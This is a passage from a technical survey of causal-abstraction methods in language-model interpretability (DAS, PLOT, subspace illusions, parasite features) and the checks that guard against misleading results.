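| City: continent | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| City: country | 57 (67) | 50 (64) | 51 (62) | 48 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 53 (57) | 52 (57) | 52 (56) | 46 (56) |

DAS had the highest average in every row, and SAE entries averaged higher than neurons in only one row, by one point. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAE entries never averaged higher than neurons. For GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John, the benchmark measures squared error. DAS had the lowest error for the subject's position (1.93, against 2.05 for neurons). No method convincingly located the carried digit in two-digit addition.

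In half of the city trials the answer should stay the same, so doing nothing again scores about 50%. Neurons and SAE entries, averaged over layers, did no better than that for a city's country. At the best layer, neurons sometimes beat DAS, as they did for the letter in ARC. A rotation can reproduce any set of neurons of the same size, so DAS must have done worse there because of the size the researchers fixed, imperfect training or poor transfer to new pairs. Swapping the whole vector also worked for the letter, probably because in some late layer the vector at the chosen token contains little besides the answer.

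In nearly all of these tests, "neurons" means coordinates of the residual stream. That space has no privileged basis, so the advantage of DAS over single coordinates is expected, and we can infer little from it about MLP neurons, with which Arora and colleagues found such small circuits. The SAE result is more surprising, because researchers train SAEs to find better units than arbitrary axes, yet the axes did at least as well for these variables.

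The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and newer methods have improved on the first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains for methods that transform the activations with nonlinear functions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations through local regions instead of one set of directions for the whole space. Its method learns its units without labels, then selects them with the same kind of mask. It beat principal components and SAEs by 3 to 16 points on the city attributes, and beat masked neurons in five of six comparisons. These results count against standard SAEs more than against unsupervised methods in general.

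*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare a new method with DAS at the same number of dimensions, and with a random subspace of that size as a control. Most of its scores, like those in the original benchmark, come from single training runs. At the one site where the run was repeated three times, the result varied by 0.9 points, so differences of a point, such as the SAE's lead on continents, are weak evidence that one method is better.

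### Finding the right place first

Researchers have to run DAS separately at every layer and position where the variable might be. PLOT, a method from Chang and colleagues, narrows the search by comparing how swaps change the output.

For each variable, the method records how a swap changes the algorithm's output on a fixed series of input pairs. This list of changes is the variable's signature. The method does the same for each candidate site in the network, which can be a neuron, a group of neurons or a whole layer. Suppose swapping variable P changes the output by 1 on the first two of four pairs, and swapping variable Q changes it by 1 on the last two. Their signatures are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A neuron with the signature (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.1) is at a squared distance of 0.06 from P and 3.26 from Q, so the neuron is a good candidate for P.

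PLOT matches all the variables and sites at once using optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving quantities from one set of places to another while keeping the total distance as small as possible. Here, the distance between a variable and a site is how much their signatures differ. Each variable starts with an equal amount to distribute among the sites. In the standard version, every site must receive its share, even if it is irrelevant. Chang and colleagues drop that requirement when there are many irrelevant sites, as in a large model. They then use a second set of pairs to choose how many of the best-matched sites to change and how strongly, and a third set to test the result.

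The signatures come from changing one site at a time, which can hide a joint code. Suppose the network outputs the yes-or-no answer and all pairs are equally common. In the exclusive-or code, either neuron's signature is then exactly as far from that of "plural" as the signature of a neuron with no effect. Two backup copies of a variable would also look irrelevant when changed one at a time. Larger sites avoid the problem as long as they contain the whole group, so it is safer to use PLOT to choose a layer and then run DAS inside it.

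In a small recurrent network that adds two four-digit binary numbers, DAS located the carries between columns with 99% accuracy when it searched only the states that PLOT selected. A full search was equally accurate but took 55 seconds instead of 15. PLOT alone reached 79% with neurons and 94% with principal components. In the network that Chang and colleagues illustrate, the three carries took 1, 2 and 1 principal components but 8, 16 and 8 of the state's 16 neurons. This type of network has a privileged basis because each neuron has its own nonlinear update, so a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that variables fit on a few neurons. The neuron search was limited, however, since it combined at most four blocks of adjacent neurons.

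Chang and colleagues also used the colour questions from MIB, again with Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Position | Letter | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked neurons | 79% | 66% | 14 |
| Masked SAE entries | 71% | 80% | 15 |
| Masked principal components | 77% | 94% | 15 |
| PLOT with neurons | 76% | 90% | 49 |
| PLOT with principal components | 76% | 96% | 68 |
| DAS in the layers PLOT selected | 88% | 87% | 25 |
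| DAS in every layer | 92% | 87% | 510 |

DAS scored best on the position, but principal components beat it on the letter. SAE features beat masked neurons on the letter and lost to them on the position, so the ranking depends on the variable even within a single task. The methods differed more in how many dimensions they used than in their scores. In one run, DAS used 32 dimensions for the position while the mask kept 1,152 of the 2,304 neurons, so the variable fits in a small subspace but is spread over many neurons.

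### Sorting inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with a method that builds on the 2021 study's search for groups of examples in which every swap succeeds.

The researchers first discard the inputs that the network gets wrong and find a candidate location, for example with DAS. They then draw a graph with inputs as points, and connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A group of inputs with at least 98% of the possible links between them forms a bucket. Finally, they train a classifier to predict a new input's bucket, to test whether the division reflects a real property of the inputs.

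In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Small to compute

output = (p AND q) OR r

where p, q and r are each true half the time. DAS found a place where swapping the supposed output had an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two buckets, one with p AND q false and the other with p AND q true. This is what one would expect if the location carried only r. When p AND q is false, the output equals r, so swapping r is as good as swapping the output. Between random inputs, a swap of r would match the predicted output 81% of the time, close to the observed figure.

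The buckets therefore pointed to a missing variable, p AND q. Li and colleagues added it to the algorithm, found it elsewhere in the network and repeated the procedure, which separated p from q. Starting from only the output, they recovered the whole formula. They could also rule out (p OR r) AND (q OR r), which gives the same answers by different steps.

They next studied how Gemma 2 2B retrieves an item from a list of ten groups to answer questions such as who filled a cup with beer. They hypothesized that the model looks up the group by its position. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The successful bucket contained mostly questions about the first three groups and the last one, and the hypothesis failed for the groups in between. A classifier that used SAE entries picked out inputs on which 98% of swaps succeeded, compared with 90% for a classifier that used only the group's position.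 SAE entries can therefore help show where a hypothesis holds, even if they are poor units for swapping.

But high accuracy within a bucket can be meaningless. In the second bucket of the logic task, p AND q is true, so the output is always true and no swap should change it. The 2021 study's rules would have excluded such a group.

The same problem affects an experiment with the city attributes in Llama 3.1 8B. DAS, trained on both goals, learned a subspace for language with an IIA of only 14.3% on new data. The method found English-speaking and Spanish-speaking buckets, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace captures a few large language groups but not language in general. However, swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change the answer, so a subspace with no effect on language would also pass. Chang and colleagues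 avoid this ambiguity in their equality experiment by scoring pairs that should change a variable separately from pairs that should not.

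## When a successful match is not a mechanism

A match can mislead even when the swaps change the network's answer. Training a map with DAS may succeed either because it finds a variable the network uses or because it creates an effect that never occurs when the network runs normally. That effect can act along a direction that mixes many neurons, so researchers could mistake it for a variable stored in a joint state.

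### Subspace illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has three hidden neurons and copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The third neuron carries x to the output. The first also holds x but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input but would change the output if it took another value.

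Swapping the third neuron's value transfers x from one input to another, as it should. Swapping the value along the direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 does too. If x is 1 for the base and 5 for the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along this direction gives (3, 2, 1), so the output, 2h₂ + h₃, becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The information about x comes from the first neuron, but the output changes through the second. Swapping the full values of both neurons gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1.

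The same test therefore gives perfect accuracy both for the claim that x lies in a single neuron and for the claim that x lies in a weighted sum of two other neurons.

A transformer's MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusion in the layer 8 MLP, using the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the order of the names, which later heads use to pick the right name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

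The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the MLP activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often it flipped the answer. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What they swapped | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
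|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 47% | 4% | 141% | 75% |
| Its connected part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0.4% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |

Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later part of the network, so the researchers counted a direction there as connected if the three main name mover heads could read it.

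In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction. Swapping the whole layer made the model slightly more confident of the right name, but if the layer carried the order of the names, the swap should have transferred that order. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

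The residual-stream direction held up much better. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because all the information at a token position must pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP, which sits on a side branch.

They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. They also showed that such swaps are closely related to a fact-editing method that makes a small change to an MLP's output weights. Hase and colleagues had found that this method works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A dormant pathway would explain why, since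 the edit can produce the new answer through it whether or not the layer stored the old one.

### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing keeps a network's activations out of the dimensions that don't affect later layers, so even a good representation will usually have a disconnected part in those dimensions.

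They apply the check to the third neuron of the toy network, which plainly carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along the connected part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the right neuron.

This calculation leaves the connected part at its shortened length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, the output does reach 5. But the connected part of the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. Both directions therefore pass the check, which can't distinguish them here. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the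 two directions. In a transformer, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate components.

Wu and colleagues also argue that an illusion that flips 4% of answers is a failed match, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They warn that the other measure, the share of the model's preference that a swap removes, can be large when nothing important has changed. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, about half the preference has gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer by itself.

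Both points are reasonable. A researcher who required high interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction, but the experiment still shows that training can produce a sizeable effect in a layer that does not normally supply the signal.

Makelov and colleagues' experiment on facts did flip answers, but Wu and colleagues criticise it for training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Such a direction matches a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and many directions could do that. A useful alignment should work on facts not used in training.

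In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues confirmed that the order of the names is easy to find in the residual stream (70% accuracy) but not in the MLP activations (4%). They then searched the attention heads of layer 8. Each head alone gave 0% accuracy, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. Accuracy approached its maximum only when they included many heads, so they concluded that the heads must act together.

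This is good evidence that the signal is spread over several heads, but it doesn't show that the heads form a conjunction. Suppose each of four heads adds an equal amount to the preference, and flipping the answer requires changing three of them. Swapping one or two heads would then score 0%, even though the heads' contributions simply add up.

### With unrestricted maps, everything matches

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. Circles and onion codes give researchers a reason to try maps that bend the space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

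- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the network clearly prefer it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate and leave at least one spare in every layer.
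- The network performs the task correctly.

The researchers prove that transformers almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training, if the weights can be any real numbers.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. It first rewrites the activation vectors in new coordinates so that each coordinate has a different value on every input. The value of any one coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable that depends on the input.

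Now suppose an experimenter swaps one coordinate. The resulting list mixes coordinates from the base and the source, and no real input produces it. The list still identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. The map has to translate the list back into an activation vector, but nothing determines which one, so the map can be defined to send it to an unused vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused vectors, because the swaps can be listed one after another while the vectors that produce each answer form a continuous region.

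The map therefore works like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to turn the chosen vector into an output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

Their experiments show that researchers can learn maps with similar effects. They repeated the equality task with nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks. Rotations were again much less accurate in the third layer than in the first. Nonlinear maps were close to perfect in all three layers, so accuracy no longer gave evidence of where the variables are. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

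The results for language models were more extreme. The algorithm for the name task had one variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also match it to the trained versions of the two smallest models, which can't do the task.

An untrained network can match an algorithm that it can't perform. Nearly every swap creates a new activation vector, and the map can be chosen so that this vector gives the right answer. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a network that gives the right answers when nothing is swapped.

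Sutter and colleagues also tested the 410-million-parameter model throughout training. The model began to do the task well at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. A rotation's accuracy tracked the model's performance much more closely. The researchers say this inclines them to favour a linear code here, but that they can't formally justify the preference. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even the rotations may have learned part of the task.

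### Single or joint depends on the maps allowed

Whether a feature appears to lie in one place or several depends on how flexible the allowed maps are. The table shows how many coordinates it takes to transfer "plural" in each of the three two-neuron codes.

| Maps allowed | Dedicated code | Weighted-sum code | Exclusive-or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: neurons only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rotations | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2, depending on how later layers read it |
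| Any invertible function | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the map for the exclusive-or code can replace the pair (A, B) with (A XOR B, B). This loses no information and gives "plural" its own coordinate. The general proof likewise assigns exactly one coordinate to every variable of every algorithm. Researchers who allow unrestricted maps therefore can't learn anything about the network from the number of coordinates.

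Researchers who claim that a variable lies in one neuron or in a joint state need to say which maps they allowed. If the neurons have a privileged basis, finding that a variable lies along one direction across two neurons is a result about the network. When the variable lies in one coordinate after a nonlinear map, the result may instead be due to the map.

The theorem doesn't apply if the maps are limited to rotations, but that limit requires assuming that the network stores its variables along directions. If the network uses an onion code instead, the search can fail even though the variable is present. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between simple and complex maps the non-linear representation dilemma, and they offer no general way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers faced a similar problem with powerful probes.

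### Parasite features

Linear maps don't fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

An alignment map can still use this neuron to control the verb by combining the neuron's axis with the direction that determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping a value from "the woman" into a sentence about "the man" then pushes the model from "is" toward "are". A researcher could conclude from this that the model chooses a plural verb for feminine subjects, which it never does.

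The researchers call the inert neuron's axis a discriminative direction, because it separates two classes of input, and the direction that changes the verb a steering direction. A parasite feature combines the two, although the network does not use the first to control the second. Subspace illusions are a special case in which the discriminative direction has no effect and the steering direction is normally inactive. More generally, both directions can be active and useful, but for different purposes.

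The theorem gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can make such a connection:

1. Along the discriminative direction, one class of inputs always lies above some threshold d and the other always lies below −d.
2. Along the steering direction, any activation vector above some threshold s produces one output, and any vector below −s produces the other.
3. The classes are far enough apart, compared with the variation within each class, to satisfy

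gap/spread > (max + s)/(2d)

Here max is the largest distance from zero that natural activations reach along the steering direction, and gap is the smallest distance between a natural activation and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. The steering and discriminative directions also can't lie along the same line.

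Suppose masculine subjects have gender values between −1.2 and −1, and feminine subjects between 1 and 1.2. The model writes a plural verb when its number value is above 1 and a singular verb when it is below −1, and every sentence starts with a number value between −2 and −1.5. Then d = 1, s = 1, max = 2, gap = 0.5 and spread = 0.2. The left side of the condition is 2.5 and the right side is 1.5, so the condition holds.

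A suitable map adds twice the difference in gender to the number value. Swapping from a feminine to a masculine subject adds at least 4, which moves even the lowest number value, −2, past the plural threshold. Swapping between two subjects of the same gender changes the number value by at most 0.4, which is too little to reach a threshold.

Linear maps can do this because they can read a difference along one direction and write any multiple of it along another. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can transfer at most half of the gender difference if the gender and number directions are at right angles. The paper proves that rotations can also find parasites, but under stricter conditions, which in this example would require d to exceed 3.

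The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answer when nothing is swapped. This assumption fails for the imaginary rule linking gender to number, because the model writes "is" for women too. So when the researchers tested this rule, they counted a swap between subjects of the same gender as successful if it left the model's preference between verbs unchanged.

They tested the rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. These maps had strong effects on new sentences, generally stronger than those of rotations alone. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5B, but in GPT-2 Medium rotations alone worked about as well, so restricting the search to rotations may not be enough protection.

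In another experiment, the researchers made Llama 3.1 8B judge a review as positive or negative depending on whether its subject was food or entertainment. Swaps between the two topics multiplied the odds of the intended judgment over the other by about 37, even with nouns and adjectives absent from the training data.

### The carried digit in Llama

The third case in *Parasite Features* concerns the carry in addition, a variable that researchers had seriously looked for, whereas nobody would propose that a model chooses verbs by gender. To add 27 and 64, a model could add the ones digits, get 11, and carry a 1 to the tens. Replacing that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should then change the answer from 91 to 81. The MIB benchmark proposed this variable, but researchers could not locate it in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, even though the model solves over 99% of the problems.

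The more flexible map did find a plane at layer 20 where swaps changed the answers as predicted. Sutter and colleagues then removed the plane from the model's activations.

| Activations removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The plane that controls the carry | 98.8% |
| A random plane, average of ten | 99.12% |

If both ones digits are random, 45% of additions require a carry, so losing the carry should have caused a drop much larger than 0.3 points, unless other parts of the model replaced it. The drop is larger than the typical variation between random planes (0.13 points), so the plane may have a small role in addition, but the model doesn't depend on it.

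The researchers then trained the map to link the same carry information to other changes, such as adding or subtracting 3. The map worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number from 1 to 10. There is no reason to think Llama has a variable that adds 3 whenever the ones digits require a carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the carry in the usual way. Llama may still represent a carry nonlinearly or elsewhere.

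The plane's geometry also suggested a parasite. When the researchers moved activations to points across the plane, the outputs changed along one diagonal, but the two classes of real input were separated along the other. Before any intervention, both classes lay in the region that left the answer unchanged. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

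### Several algorithms and several locations

One network can match several algorithms, and one algorithm can match several subspaces of the same network. Sutter and colleagues note that Méloux and colleagues demonstrated both in 2025.

The earlier addition network, with A = x, B = y and C = z, shows how easily the first problem occurs. It matches an algorithm that starts with x + y when an experimenter swaps A and B together, and matches one that starts with y + z equally well when the experimenter swaps B and C. A third algorithm can start with x + z. The network computes none of these partial sums as a separate stage, and neuron B belongs to the "joint state" in two of the three accounts.

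The toy network of Makelov and colleagues has the reverse problem, since the third neuron and a mixture of the other two both match x. Wu and colleagues see these as two valid descriptions rather than one real mechanism and one false one. They compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. On that view, finding that a joint state matches a variable doesn't rule out a single neuron that matches it just as well. The parasite problem is different, because even a search's only solution could be a parasite.

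### Activations that no input produces

Swaps can also put a network into states that it never enters on its own. Suppose a network's activation vectors for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the top point gives a point √2·r from the centre, which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps between neurons will produce points outside the original shape unless that shape is a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

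They also found such divergence in three common kinds of experiment: moving activations by the average difference between two classes, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

In the weighted-sum code for "plural", A + B is 1 for singulars and 3 for plurals on real inputs, so a network could place its threshold at 1.5 or 2.5 and always be right. Copying A = 0 from a singular into the plural state (1, 2) gives (0, 2), with a sum of 2. The network with the 1.5 threshold then answers "plural" and the one with the 2.5 threshold answers "singular", although they agree on every real input. The swap shows how each network responds to a state that no real input produces.

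Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. The same divergence can be harmless to one claim and pernicious to another. A change that cancels out in the next layer's weighted sums can't affect a claim about that layer's output, but it can undermine a claim about what each neuron contributed to the sums. Claims about single neurons are therefore more vulnerable to divergence than claims about whole layers.

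A partial remedy is to add a term to the training of the alignment map that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a model with 7 billion parameters, this term reduced the divergence between swapped and natural activations without lowering accuracy. A version that applied only to the subspaces holding the variables improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. Neither version is certain to prevent parasites, since a parasite can move the network into a state that is natural for other inputs but wrong for the current one.

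### Which checks catch which problems

Several papers, including *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), have called for more careful checks on interpretability results. The easiest check is to limit the kind of map allowed. Allowing only rotations excludes the lookup tables in the theorem and would also have avoided the carry parasite in Llama. But it would not have prevented the illusion in GPT-2's MLP, which needed only a rotation and a single dimension.

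Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps for the name task on names not used in training, the maps failed. This check would probably also reject directions trained on one pair of facts. The MLP direction and the parasites pass it because they rely on regularities that the new inputs share.

Ablation tests whether the network needs what the researcher found, but the result depends on what the researcher removes. In the three-neuron network, removing the misleading direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 from the activations (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to zero. This makes the direction seem necessary, but the output changes only because the ablation activates the dormant neuron. Removing the whole plane of h₁ and h₂ leaves the output at x, which is the right result. Removing the whole plane in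 Llama was therefore a better test than removing only the direction the researchers had swapped. Backup components can still compensate for the loss of something the network uses, which makes it look unnecessary.

Geometric checks test how the match works. For an MLP, researchers can remove the disconnected part of a direction or swap the entire layer, and both tests exposed the illusion in GPT-2. Given Wu and colleagues' objection, a large disconnected part isn't sufficient evidence by itself, so the whole-layer swap is a useful second test. For a plane, researchers can map the outputs at every point and check whether real inputs lie where they should under the proposed variable. This is harder for a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, like those researchers found in Alpaca using Boundless DAS.

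Controls show how well the method scores when there is no mechanism to find. A high score on an untrained network, or on a trained one that can't do the task, means the map supplies at least part of the solution. A low score is less informative, because training can create directions that distinguish inputs and steer outputs, which an untrained network lacks. Testing a deliberately absurd algorithm on the same trained network avoids this weakness. *Parasite Features* did this with an algorithm in which the carry adds 3 instead of 10.
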